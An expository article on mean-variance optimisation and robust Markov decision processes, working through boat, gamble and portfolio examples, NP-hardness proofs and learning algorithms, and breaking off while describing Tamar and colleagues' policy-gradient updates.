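# Mean-variance optimisation and robust Markov decision processes as approaches to safer policies

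## Decision processes and two sources of risk

Mean-variance optimisation and robust Markov decision processes are two ways of choosing actions more cautiously than by average reward alone. Mean-variance optimisation penalises or rules out plans whose results vary too widely. A robust Markov decision process allows for the possibility that the model of the world is wrong, and judges each plan by its average result under the worst plausible model. Fund managers and process engineers face both variable results and models that may be wrong, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards how to act.

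Both approaches start from the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions.

### States, actions and values

An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the current state and action.

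*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a three-state example, which a fishing boat can illustrate. In the harbour, the skipper chooses to sail north or south. The fish are in the north with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise in the south, so a trip north fills the net with probability p and a trip south with probability 1 − p. A full net earns a reward of 1 and an empty net earns 0. The boat then returns to the harbour, and the skipper chooses again.

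A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. "Always go north" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin each morning". A policy may also depend on past events, as in "go north unless the last two trips failed".

The return is the total reward collected over a run. In a run without end that total could grow without limit, so most authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

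R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.5, the first full net counts for 0.5, because the sale comes one step after the choice, and a full net on the second trip counts for 0.125. Practical work uses values of γ much closer to 1. The return is random, since two boats with the same policy can have different luck.

The value function v(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. For "always north" it is 0.5 in the harbour, 1.25 with a full net and 0.25 with an empty one. These values are consistent with each other. A full net is worth the sale plus the discounted value of being back in the harbour, 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The harbour is worth the discounted expected value of the next state, 0.5 × (0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.5. A value function can also be defined for a state and an action. For example, sailing south once from the harbour and north ever after is worth 0.25.

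The Bellman equation states this consistency in general. For the best policy it reads

v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Grand-Clément proves that the equation has exactly one solution, and that an agent who takes a maximising action in every state does as well as possible from any starting point. Such an agent needs neither memory nor dice. Both of these conveniences can disappear once the objective is something other than average reward.

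Dynamic programming methods solve the Bellman equation by working through the states. The simplest, value iteration, starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the equation's right-hand side. From a guess of zero everywhere, successive sweeps give the harbour values of 0, 0.375, 0.375, 0.469, 0.469 and 0.492, approaching 0.5. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. By Grand-Clément's bound, eleven sweeps bring every value in the boat example within 0.01 of the true value. With γ at 0.99, the bound rises to 922 sweeps, so problems that give more weight to future rewards take longer.

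### Learning without the transition probabilities

A skipper who does not know p cannot work out the sum in the Bellman equation, but can still learn from trips. The usual tool is the temporal-difference error, the gap between a value estimate and what the next step suggests it should have been:

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

After each step, the learner adds a small fraction of δ to v(s). If all estimates start at zero, the first sale of a full net gives an error of 1, and a step size of 0.1 raises the estimate for "full net" to 0.1. The next trip that finds fish then gives an error of 0.05 in the harbour, so the effect of the reward spreads backwards to the decision that led to it.

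Errors remain even when the estimates are correct. A trip north then produces an error of 0.125 if it finds the shoal and −0.375 if it misses. These errors average to zero because trips find the shoal three times as often as they miss it, but individual errors stay the same size as long as the sea is unpredictable. Their size therefore gives some information about risk, as well as about how much the agent has left to learn.

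Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Let x be the probability of sailing north. The expected return from the harbour is then 1/6 + x/3, which rises with x, so a skipper who keeps increasing x in small steps ends up always sailing north. A skipper who doesn't know the formula can estimate the slope from sampled runs. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) describes the standard method, which multiplies the total reward of a run by the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. The average of that product equals the true gradient, and the calculation does not need the transition probabilities because they do not depend on x.

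A single trip with x = 0.5 shows that it works. The multiplier is 2 for a trip north and −2 for a trip south. Trips are split evenly between north, where three in four yield a catch, and south, where one in four do. The multiplier times the catch therefore averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is the rate at which the expected catch per trip grows with x.

Whole-run rewards are noisy, so many systems add a critic, which estimates values, to the part that chooses actions. The critic's temporal-difference error then replaces the run's total reward. The error of 0.125 after a good trip makes north slightly more likely, and the error of −0.375 after a bad one makes it less likely. Policy gradient methods generally guarantee only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

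### What "expensive to optimise" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size. Doubling the input size then multiplies that limit by a constant, however large the input already is. Computer scientists use the existence of such an algorithm as a rough test of whether a problem is tractable.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm cannot exist, though the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability that none exists at 96%. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so a method may still do well on the ones people care about.

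The number of additions, multiplications and comparisons a strongly polynomial algorithm performs depends only on how many numbers the input contains, not on how many digits each one has, and its memory use must also be polynomial. Older general methods for linear programming (maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints) are not strongly polynomial because they perform more operations when the data take more bits to write down, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026, as Kalai reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

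That result applies to ordinary MDPs because an MDP with discounting is a linear program. It has one unknown per state and one inequality per state and action, so the boat needs three unknowns and six inequalities. There is therefore now a strongly polynomial algorithm for maximising average reward, whatever the discount factor. The practical methods also need little computation. One sweep of value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about ten million operations, which is trivial for a modern computer. Any claim that cautious methods need too much computation has to be judged against this baseline.

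### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the skipper knows for certain that p is 0.75. One trip north in four still comes back empty. The return from the harbour has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of about 0.22. Only a change of policy can reduce this variance, however many records the skipper keeps. Tamar and colleagues call this randomness, which belongs to the system itself, inherent uncertainty.

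Their other term, parametric uncertainty, covers imperfect knowledge of the model. If the skipper estimated p as 0.75 from a short logbook, the true p might be 0.4. North would then be the wrong ground, and always sailing there would have an expected return of 0.27 instead of 0.5. A longer logbook does reduce this kind of uncertainty.

This second situation is the normal one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the standard theory assumes the transition probabilities are known precisely, while in reinforcement learning they must be estimated from data, with some statistical error. Grand-Clément objects to the obvious approach of planning as if the best single estimate, the nominal model, were true. The objection is that values depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under the estimate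 may do badly under probabilities quite close to it. Over a long run, a small error in one transition enters the calculation every time the agent passes through that state.

The two kinds of risk can be hard to tell apart in practice. A skipper who has seen three empty nets in a row may have had bad luck or may have the wrong value of p, and three nets are too few to tell which. But the two risks need different remedies, and a method designed for one may not account for the other.

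### The two criteria as formulas

Write J for the mean of the return under a policy π and V for its variance. The mean-variance criterion comes as a penalty or as a limit:

maximise J(π) − λV(π), or maximise J(π) subject to V(π) ≤ b.

The number λ sets how heavily the planner penalises variance, and b is the most variance the planner will tolerate. Tamar and colleagues list several related criteria, including the smallest variance for a required mean and the Sharpe ratio J/√V, which mutual funds report every year. Another, J − c√V, penalises the standard deviation instead of the variance. They prefer such criteria to more complex risk measures partly because people seem to understand variance well.

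Some authors use the per-step variance, which is the variance of the reward at a randomly drawn step, in place of the variance of the whole return. The two can differ greatly. Suppose one machine alternates between paying 1 and 0, and another tosses a coin once and then pays either ten 1s or ten 0s. At a random step each machine pays 1 half the time, so the per-step variance is 0.25 for both. Over ten steps the first machine always pays 5 in total, while the second pays 10 or nothing, so the variance of the return is 0 for the first and 25 for the second. Tamar and colleagues chose the variance of the whole return because the per-step variance does not depend on the order in which rewards arrive.

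Penalising the variance of the total reward makes dynamic programming hard to apply. The Bellman equation works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. With a variance penalty, it can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Sobel recognised this difficulty in 1982, and Tamar and colleagues report that many problems of this kind are NP-hard even when the planner knows the model exactly. They use policy gradients to seek a local optimum instead.

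The robust criterion leaves variance aside and puts the model in doubt:

maximise over π the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in 𝒫.

Here 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, the collection of transition models that the planner treats as possible. Grand-Clément gives a simple version in which each probability may lie within some distance of its estimate, with a smaller distance where there are more data. Suilen and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions to raise the reward, and an opponent called "nature", which is only a device for finding the worst case, chooses probabilities from the set to lower it.

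Suppose p for the boat can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Always sailing north guarantees an expected return of 0.27, which is its value at p = 0.4, and always sailing south guarantees 0.07. Tossing a coin each morning gives an expected return of 0.33 whatever p is, and no policy that ignores the past guarantees more. But if the estimate of p = 0.75 is right, the skipper gives up a third of the expected return by tossing the coin. The choice may also be hard to defend. Grand-Clément remarks that randomised rules can be difficult to explain in medicine, where the action is a patient's treatment. The coin also doesn't reduce the spread of returns. At p = 0.75 the variance is 0.067, compared with 0.05 for always sailing north.

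### A choice among three options

Even in a single decision, the criteria can rank the options differently. Option A yields 10 or 0 with equal probability. Option B yields 4 for certain. Option C yields 5 with an estimated probability of 0.95 and otherwise nothing, but the true probability of getting 5 may be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, by the best estimate | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | A |
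| Mean minus 0.1 × variance, by the best estimate | 2.5 | 4 | 4.63 | C |
| Worst-case mean | 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Worst case of mean minus 0.1 × variance | 2.5 | 4 | 2.4 | B |

The variance of A is 25, so the penalty halves its score. If the estimated probability of 0.95 is correct, C has a variance of only 1.19 and the highest score. The penalty is calculated from that estimate, so it does not account for the possibility that the estimate is wrong. If the probability is actually 0.6, the mean of C falls to 3, its variance rises to 6 and its score drops to 2.4.

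The worst-case mean accounts for this and rules out C, but it ranks A highest, even though A leaves the agent with nothing half the time. This criterion treats A as riskless because the coin is known to be fair. Only the worst case of the penalised score accounts for both risks, and it ranks B highest. If further trials raised the lowest plausible probability for C above about 0.86, C would rank highest again.

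The mean-variance choice depends on λ, which somebody has to set. The choice is C for any λ between about 0.01 and 0.63, A below that range, and B above it. It also depends on the units of reward. If every payment were ten times as large, average reward would rank the options as before, but variance would grow a hundredfold, and with λ still at 0.1 the choice would switch from C to B. Under the standard-deviation form, rescaling the payments would not change the choice.

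Variance also counts good surprises as risk. An option that paid 4 or 26 on a fair coin could never do worse than B, yet its score would be 15 − 12.1 = 2.9, which is lower than B's. The worst-case mean has a different weakness. It depends entirely on the edge of the uncertainty set, so a probability of 0.6 there has the same effect whether it is a serious possibility or barely consistent with the data. Worst-case planning and variance penalties are mathematically linked, but the table shows why they should not be treated as interchangeable.

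In both approaches, "safer" means that the reward the designer specified varies less or has a better worst case. If the skipper's reward counts fish sold but not damage to the seabed, a cautious policy may deliver a steady catch while continuing to damage the seabed. Gehring and Precup objected in 2013 that both approaches take much more computation to optimise than average reward, and that neither learns the ordinary value function separately, so nobody can recover it later.

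## The best average reward under a limit on variance

In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) studied whether caution makes a good policy harder to compute. They assumed that the planner knows every transition probability, so learning plays no part. Their MDPs have a finite horizon, so every run ends after a fixed number of steps T, and the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards. They ask whether some policy has a return with a mean of at least m and a variance of at most b.

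A planner who can answer this yes-or-no question can also find the highest mean possible under a variance limit, by repeatedly halving the range in which that mean must lie. If the range is 0 to 100, ten answers narrow it to a width of less than 0.1.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis suggest two uses. Clients may judge a fund manager by the mean and variance of a year's result, while the manager can rebalance the fund several times during the year. A manufacturer that deposits material on a surface may want the coating to be thick on average, but also want the components to be similar to each other.

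### A two-stage example

In the first stage of a small MDP adapted from their paper, the agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second stage, it can take a further reward of 1 or decline it. The agent has four deterministic policies.

| When the agent takes the second reward | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Mean of the squared return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
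| Only after a 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only after a 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Never | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Always taking the second reward gives the best mean, 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. If the planner allows no variance, the agent must take the second reward after bad luck and refuse it after good luck, so its return is always 1. A penalty of λ times the variance can lead to the same choice. Always taking the reward then scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and refusing it after good luck scores 1, so refusing scores higher when λ exceeds 2.

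Solving the Bellman equation cannot produce this policy, because the solution's last action does not depend on the rewards already received. The last stage offers a certain 1 or a certain 0, and neither has any variance, so a planner who considered only that stage would always take the 1. But the variance of the total reward also depends on how the rewards from the two stages are correlated. The agent cancels variance from the first stage by taking more in the second when the first gave less.

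The refusal is also hard to stick to. An agent that replans after receiving the first 1 will take the reward it had planned to refuse, because taking it no longer carries any risk. If it does so every time, the variance rises to 0.25. The zero-variance policy therefore works only if the agent commits to it before the first stage and does not replan.

### Memory and randomisation

An agent that maximises average reward needs neither memory nor dice. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that both can help once variance matters.

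To show that memory can help, they also let the agent in the two-stage example quit at the start with nothing. Suppose that the variance must be zero. An agent that sees only the time and the current state cannot match its second reward to its first, so it has to quit and its mean return is 0, whereas an agent that remembers the first reward can guarantee a return of 1.

Randomising can increase the average reward even when there is only one decision. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. If the limit on variance is 0.5, an agent that can't randomise has to choose the first action and gets 0. An agent that chooses the second action with probability p has a mean reward of p and a variance of 2p − p², which stays within the limit up to p ≈ 0.29.

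Dice lose their use when the planner penalises variance instead of limiting it. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, derive a formula for an agent that follows one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p:

V = pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂ + p(1 − p)(J₁ − J₂)²

The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' means, but its variance is the weighted average of their variances plus a term that is never negative. The mixture's penalised score therefore cannot exceed the better of the two policies' scores. A mixture can still be the best choice under a limit on variance, because it may stay within the limit when the policy with the higher mean does not. In the two-stage example with a limit of 0.1, an agent that always takes the reward after a 0, and takes it with probability 0.22 after a 1, has a mean of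 1.11, while an agent that does not randomise can get a mean of only 1.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that an agent that can randomise needs only the time, the current state and the reward accumulated so far. An agent that cannot randomise may gain from a longer memory, but only because it can use past events as a source of randomness. For example, it could accept a gamble only if some rare and irrelevant event happened two steps earlier.

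### Refusing reward after good luck

The refusal in the two-stage example also occurs in larger problems. Piribauer and colleagues describe a process equivalent to tossing a coin until the first tail, with a reward of 1 for every head and the option to take one more reward of 1 at the end. With λ = 1, they compare policies that accept this offer only below some number of heads. The best of them accepts after no heads or one head and refuses after two or more, so it turns down the free reward in a quarter of all games. Its mean is 1.75 and its variance 1.19, for a score of 0.56. Always accepting raises both the mean and the variance to 2, which lowers the score to 0.

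If a planner slightly raises one possible return R, the penalised score changes in proportion to 1 − 2λ(R − J), where J is the mean return. The score therefore improves only while R is below the cut-off, J + 1/(2λ). In the coin game the cut-off is 2.25, so most of a step from 2 to 3 lies above it.

Piribauer and colleagues prove that this happens in general for MDPs with non-negative rewards in which every run eventually ends. For each such MDP and each λ, they compute a level of accumulated reward above which every optimal policy must minimise the expected remaining reward.

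Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, call this a conceptual flaw. In their view, a risk-averse agent should keep very low returns unlikely, without being discouraged from improving a run that is already going well. They looked for other penalties that would do this.

Replacing the variance with the semi-variance, which counts only deviations below the mean, does not solve the problem. Suppose a run pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent can add 1 to the good outcome. This raises the mean from 5 to 5.5, but the bad outcome is then further below the mean, so the semi-variance rises from 12.5 to 15.1. With λ = 0.2 the score falls slightly, so the agent refuses the improvement. Baier and colleagues prove that for every positive λ there are MDPs in which an optimal agent has to behave this way.

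Penalising the mean absolute deviation instead of the variance guarantees that extra reward on a good run never lowers the objective, but only if the penalty weight λ is at most 1/2. The mean absolute deviation averages the distances from the mean without squaring them, and it equals twice the average shortfall below the mean. Extra reward on a good run increases each shortfall by no more than it increases the mean, so the deviation grows at most twice as fast as the mean. The penalty is at most half the deviation, so its increase cannot exceed the gain in the mean.

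This repair makes the computation harder. For a fixed policy, a computer can find the variance of the return in polynomial time, but comparing the mean absolute deviation with a given threshold is PP-hard, even when no state can occur twice in a run. PP-hard problems are at least as difficult as every problem in NP. Baier and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that penalises returns below a fixed threshold. This rule never requires an agent to refuse reward after good luck, and it is easier to optimise than the absolute deviation.

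How much the refusal matters depends on the application. In *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes*, the journal version of their paper, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2013) concede that the refusal makes using the criterion in multi-period fund management debatable. They add that a variance limit can produce strange choices even in a single decision, since an investor may have to forgo a certain profit. A coin toss that pays 1 or 5 has a variance of 4, so a limit of 3 excludes it, and an investor who does not randomise would have to settle for nothing. They consider the criterion clearly meaningful in engineering. A coating that is too thick makes a component differ from the others, as does one that is too thin, so it is reasonable to count deviations in both directions.

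### Why the problem is NP-hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that their question is NP-hard by starting from the partition problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The list 1, 2, 3 can be split this way because 1 + 2 = 3, but the list 1, 2, 4 cannot because its total is odd.

They turn any such list into an MDP. A run begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, the run ends at once with a return of 0. On tails, the agent passes through one state for each integer on the list, and then the run ends. In the state for the integer r, the agent chooses a reward of r or −r.

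The planner now asks whether any policy has zero variance, whatever its mean. Half of all runs return 0, so the variance is zero only if the other half also return 0. The agent must therefore choose signs that make the list sum to zero. For 1, 2, 3, it can choose 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so such a policy exists. For 1, 2, 4, the possible totals are ±1, ±3, ±5 and ±7, so no policy has zero variance. The totals closest to zero, 1 and −1, give a variance of 0.25.

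An algorithm that answered the mean-variance question in polynomial time would therefore also solve the partition problem in polynomial time, since building the MDP takes little computation. This holds even if the policy can use memory or randomise, because every sequence of signs the agent might choose has to make the signed numbers sum to zero.

The MDP in this proof has only one coin toss and two actions per integer, and the planner knows all of it. Maximising the average return is trivial, because the agent always chooses the plus sign. The difficulty comes from the variance alone, before any trade-off with the mean.

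### Policies that see only the time and the state

The partition problem is hard only when the integers are large. A list of 60 integers allows about 10¹⁸ choices of sign. But if none of the integers exceeds 1,000, there are at most 60,001 different totals, and a computer can go through the list while recording which totals are reachable. If the integers have twenty digits each, that record can become too long to store.

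Such a shortcut probably doesn't exist for an agent that sees only the time and the current state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the question is strongly NP-hard for this kind of agent, meaning that it stays NP-hard even if all the numbers are small. Their proof uses only rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

This proof starts from 3-satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a list of logical clauses such as "x₂ or not x₄ or x₅", the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In the corresponding MDP, chance either ends the run immediately with a reward of 0 or sends the agent to a state that represents one of the clauses. There the agent picks one of the clause's three variables. It receives 1 if the variable appears without "not" and −1 if it appears with "not", then moves to a state for that variable, where it chooses a final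 reward of 1 or −1.

The variance is zero only if the final reward cancels the one before it. An agent that remembered its last reward would choose the opposite sign, but one that sees only the variable's state has to make the same choice whichever clause it came from. Its choice therefore works like a truth value, with −1 for true and 1 for false. It can cancel every reward only if a single assignment satisfies all the clauses.

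Withholding information from the policy therefore lowers the attainable performance and makes the computation harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis see no reason to consider these restricted policies further. Some users may still want them, since a rule that depends only on the current situation is shorter and easier to explain than one that also depends on a running total.

### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

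If the agent may remember its accumulated reward, the planner can treat each combination of state and accumulated reward as a state of a larger MDP. In the two-stage example, "second stage with 0 so far" and "second stage with 1 so far" become separate states, so the agent can act differently in each.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe the larger MDP with a linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities that the agent is in a given combined state at a given time and takes a given action. Its constraints ensure that the probability of leaving each state matches the probability of arriving there. Any solution gives a policy in which the agent chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the state's total probability.

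The mean return is the sum of each final total times its probability. The second moment, the mean of the squared return, is the sum of each squared total times its probability. Both are linear in the unknowns, so the attainable pairs of mean and second moment form a polygon. In the two-stage example it is a parallelogram whose corners are the four policies in the table, at (1.5, 2.5), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0.5, 0.5). Randomised policies fill the area between them.

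The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, and subtracting that square turns the straight edges into curves. Halfway between "always" and "only after a 0", the mean is 1.25 and the second moment is 1.75, so the variance is 1.75 − 1.25² ≈ 0.19. The average of the two policies' variances is 0.125, but no policy combines that variance with a mean of 1.25. The attainable pairs of mean and variance therefore do not form a convex set, so linear programming cannot search them directly.

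If the planner fixes the mean exactly, one linear program gives the answer, because the square of the mean is then a constant and a limit on the variance becomes a limit on the second moment. Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no exact method of this kind for a mean with only a lower bound, and left open whether one exists. Instead, they divide the range of possible means into narrow intervals and solve one linear program for each. The answer is approximate, and narrower intervals make it more accurate. If the rewards are not whole numbers, the planner first rounds them down to multiples of some small amount.

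They also sketch a method that resembles the Bellman equation. It works backwards from the last step, but for each combined state it stores a polygon of attainable moments instead of a single value. They expect it to be faster in practice than solving many linear programs.

The amount of computation both methods need depends on the size of the rewards. If all rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the reward accumulated over T steps can take at most 2KT + 1 values. An MDP with 100 states, 50 steps and rewards of up to 10 therefore grows to at most 100,100 combined states, which is large but manageable. Recording the same rewards in hundredths of a unit adds only two digits to each number and leaves the problem unchanged, but it raises K to 1,000 and the limit to about ten million combined states.

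Such an algorithm is pseudopolynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers but not in the number of digits needed to write them. It is useful when rewards are small whole numbers, but much less so when they are precise amounts of money. A faster method for linear programming would not remove the dependence on magnitude, because the linear program itself grows with the rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that even the version with a fixed mean has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

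### Stronger hardness results since 2011

Later work suggests that the worst case is worse than it had seemed. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) studied a related question about total cost: whether the leader of a research project can choose actions that keep it within its budget with a probability of at least 0.85. Minimising the expected cost does not answer this question. They point out that someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average.

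Haase and Kiefer show that if no state can occur twice in a run, this question is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The class of such problems, PSPACE, contains NP and is probably larger. If states can recur, the question is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

Piribauer and colleagues extended these bounds to the penalised criterion. They start from the problem of deciding whether an agent can make its total equal a given number with certainty, which is hard in the same way. They then add a coin toss that ends half of all runs with that number, much as Mannor and Tsitsiklis ended half of theirs with 0. With a large enough λ, the penalised score reaches the number only if every other run also ends with it. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given penalised score is therefore PSPACE-hard without recurring states and EXPTIME-hard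 with them.

The EXPTIME-hardness result is stronger than NP-hardness. It proves that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whereas NP-hardness rules one out only if P and NP differ. Piribauer and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs exponential memory, which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds on the problem's complexity. Baier and colleagues still list the same bounds in 2024.

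These results also correct a remark by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that deciding whether the agent can force a given total is NP-complete. The problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is not in NP unless NP and PSPACE are equal. For a problem in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here, a policy may need a separate instruction for each of exponentially many accumulated totals, so there may be no short solution to check.

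Piribauer and colleagues show how to find, in polynomial time, a policy with the smallest variance among those with the highest possible mean. This policy needs neither memory nor randomisation. The planner first discards every action that would lower the mean. All remaining policies have the same mean from each state, so the variance obeys a recursion that dynamic programming can solve. A planner who uses variance only to break ties therefore avoids the hardness results. If the planner must trade mean against variance, Gehring and Precup's objection about computation is correct in the worst case, at least when the planner insists on the exact optimum.

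### An algorithm from 2025

Most planners would accept a good policy without proof that it is the best. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) offers a method for finding one. Xia and Yu describe their work as the first to solve this long-standing problem, though they do not cite Mannor and Tsitsiklis.

Adding the accumulated reward to the state is not enough to bring back the Bellman equation for the penalised criterion. The penalty depends on the distance between the return and its mean, and the mean depends on what the agent would have done in runs that did not happen. Xia and Yu get round this by replacing the mean with a fixed number y, which they call the pseudo mean. The average of (R − y)² is smallest when y equals the true mean, where it is the variance. It follows that

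max over π of (J − λV) = max over y of max over π of E[R − λ(R − y)²].

For a fixed y, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP that dynamic programming can solve exactly. The state includes the amount still missing from the target y. Each reward reduces that amount, and at the end of the run the agent receives a penalty of λ times the square of what is left.

Trying every possible y would take too long, so the algorithm sets y to the current policy's mean return, finds the best policy for that y, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. Each round that changes the policy improves the true score, unless the old and new policies tie. The ordinary mean return remains available because the algorithm computes it separately in every round.

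Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm ends at a local optimum, but the two-stage example shows how it can miss the best policy. With λ = 3, refusing the second reward after a first reward of 1 scores 1, and always taking it scores 0.75. If the algorithm starts from "always", it sets y to 1.5. After a first reward of 1, the agent can finish with 1 or 2, which are equally far from 1.5, so it chooses the larger return. The policy therefore doesn't change and the algorithm stops, whatever the value of λ. If the algorithm starts from "never", it sets y to 0.5, the agent takes the second reward only after a first reward of 0, and the algorithm reaches the best policy after one change.

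Xia and Yu also give conditions under which the algorithm always finds the global optimum. The states and actions must form continuous, convex ranges, and both the next state and the reward must depend linearly on the current state and action. They tested the method on three problems, two of which satisfy these conditions.

The first test is a portfolio example that Li and Ng had solved with a formula in 2000. An investor starts with a wealth of 1 and divides it among one riskless and three risky securities over four periods, with λ = 2. The algorithm converged to the formula's result, an expected final wealth of 10.1, from five different starting values of y. Such a high figure is possible because the model doesn't limit borrowing, and under the formula the investor begins by putting about 26.5 times the initial wealth into the risky securities.

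This formula can also give up reward. Once the investor has enough money to reach about 10.4 at the riskless rate, the formula switches to selling the risky securities short, even though they have higher expected returns. The investor then earns less on average than by leaving all the money in the riskless security.

In the second test, a manager controls how fast a queue is served over four periods and tries to keep costs low and steady. The algorithm found the global optimum from every starting value. Xia and Yu chose initial workloads for which the queue cannot run empty or overflow within the four periods. Otherwise, the problem would not be linear and the guarantee would not apply.

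The third test, an inventory problem, falls outside the guarantee. A shop holds up to 10 units of stock, faces random demand for 0 to 10 units in each of ten periods, and decides how much to order. Xia and Yu compared the algorithm with a fine grid search over y. With an initial stock of 0 to 4 units, the algorithm found the best grid value from all five starting points. With 5 to 10 units, it sometimes stopped at a local optimum, though the scores were close to the best. When it started from a very high y of 500, it reached the global optimum in every case.

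With λ = 2, a shop that begins with 10 units of free stock scores lower than one that begins with none, an oddity in the inventory figures that Xia and Yu do not discuss. The free stock raises the mean return from 54.4 to 74.0, but it also raises the variance from 67.35 to 131.65, so the score falls from −80.3 to −189.3.

These results are consistent with the hardness proofs. Finding a local optimum does not answer Mannor and Tsitsiklis's question, and even one round of the algorithm can take a long time because the inner MDP's state has to include accumulated reward. The inventory problem has only 701 possible totals and 11 stock levels, but with finely graded rewards the state space would grow as it does in the linear program.

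The partition MDP shows how the algorithm can fail and why it needs its conditions. For the list 1, 2, 3, with λ = 3 and a starting policy that chooses plus signs everywhere, the total on tails goes from 6 to 4 to 2, and the algorithm stops there even though the list can be balanced. If the agent could choose any reward between −r and r, as the convexity condition requires, it could balance every list by choosing 0 each time.

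## A portfolio policy learned with a variance penalty

The methods of Mannor and Tsitsiklis and of Xia and Yu need a complete model of the task. In 2012 Tamar and colleagues showed how an agent can learn a mean-variance policy from sampled runs alone. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard even with a model, so they aimed for a local optimum.

In these tasks, every run starts in the same state and ends when the agent returns to it. The policy's parameters θ set the probability of each action in each state, and the agent adjusts them slightly after every run.

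### The gradient of the variance

Let R be the return of a run and z the gradient of the log-probability of its actions, summed over the steps. The ordinary policy gradient is ∇J = E[Rz], where J is the mean return. The same formula holds with R² in place of R, so the gradient of the second moment M is ∇M = E[R²z]. Since V = M − J², the gradient of the variance is

∇V = E[R²z] − 2J∇J.

The single gamble from the previous section can serve as a check on the formula. One action pays 0, the other pays 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent gambles with probability x. The variance is 2x − x², so its slope at x = 0.5 is 1. At that point z is 2 if the agent gambles and −2 if it does not. Only a winning gamble has a non-zero return. It occurs in a quarter of all runs and gives Rz = 4 and R²z = 8, so the averages over all runs are 1 and 2. The formula gives 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, which matches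 the slope.

### Why one run is not enough

A learner can get unbiased estimates of E[Rz] and E[R²z] from a single run, but not of the product J∇J. In a single run, R estimates the mean J, and Rz estimates its gradient ∇J. These two estimates depend on each other, so the average of their product is not J∇J.

Using R in place of J can give the estimate the wrong sign. The estimate becomes R²z − 2R × Rz = −R²z, which averages to −∇M. For the gamble, that average is −2 instead of 1, so an agent that used this estimate to reduce its variance would gamble more often.

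Tamar and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of estimating a random variable's variance from a single draw. Two independent runs of the same policy would solve it, because the return from the first run multiplied by Rz from the second averages to J∇J. This method, called double sampling, requires two runs for every policy update.

### Running estimates on a faster schedule

Tamar and colleagues avoid the second run by remembering earlier ones. Their agent keeps a running mean J̃ and a running variance Ṽ, and after each run it makes three updates:

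J̃ ← J̃ + α(R − J̃)

Ṽ ← Ṽ + α(R² − J̃² − Ṽ)

θ ← θ + β(R − w(R² − 2J̃R))z

The published version of the last update omits the R after J̃, but the gradient formula requires it. The agent maximises J − λ × max(0, V − b)², so the weight w is 2λ(Ṽ − b) when the estimated variance Ṽ exceeds the limit b, and zero otherwise.

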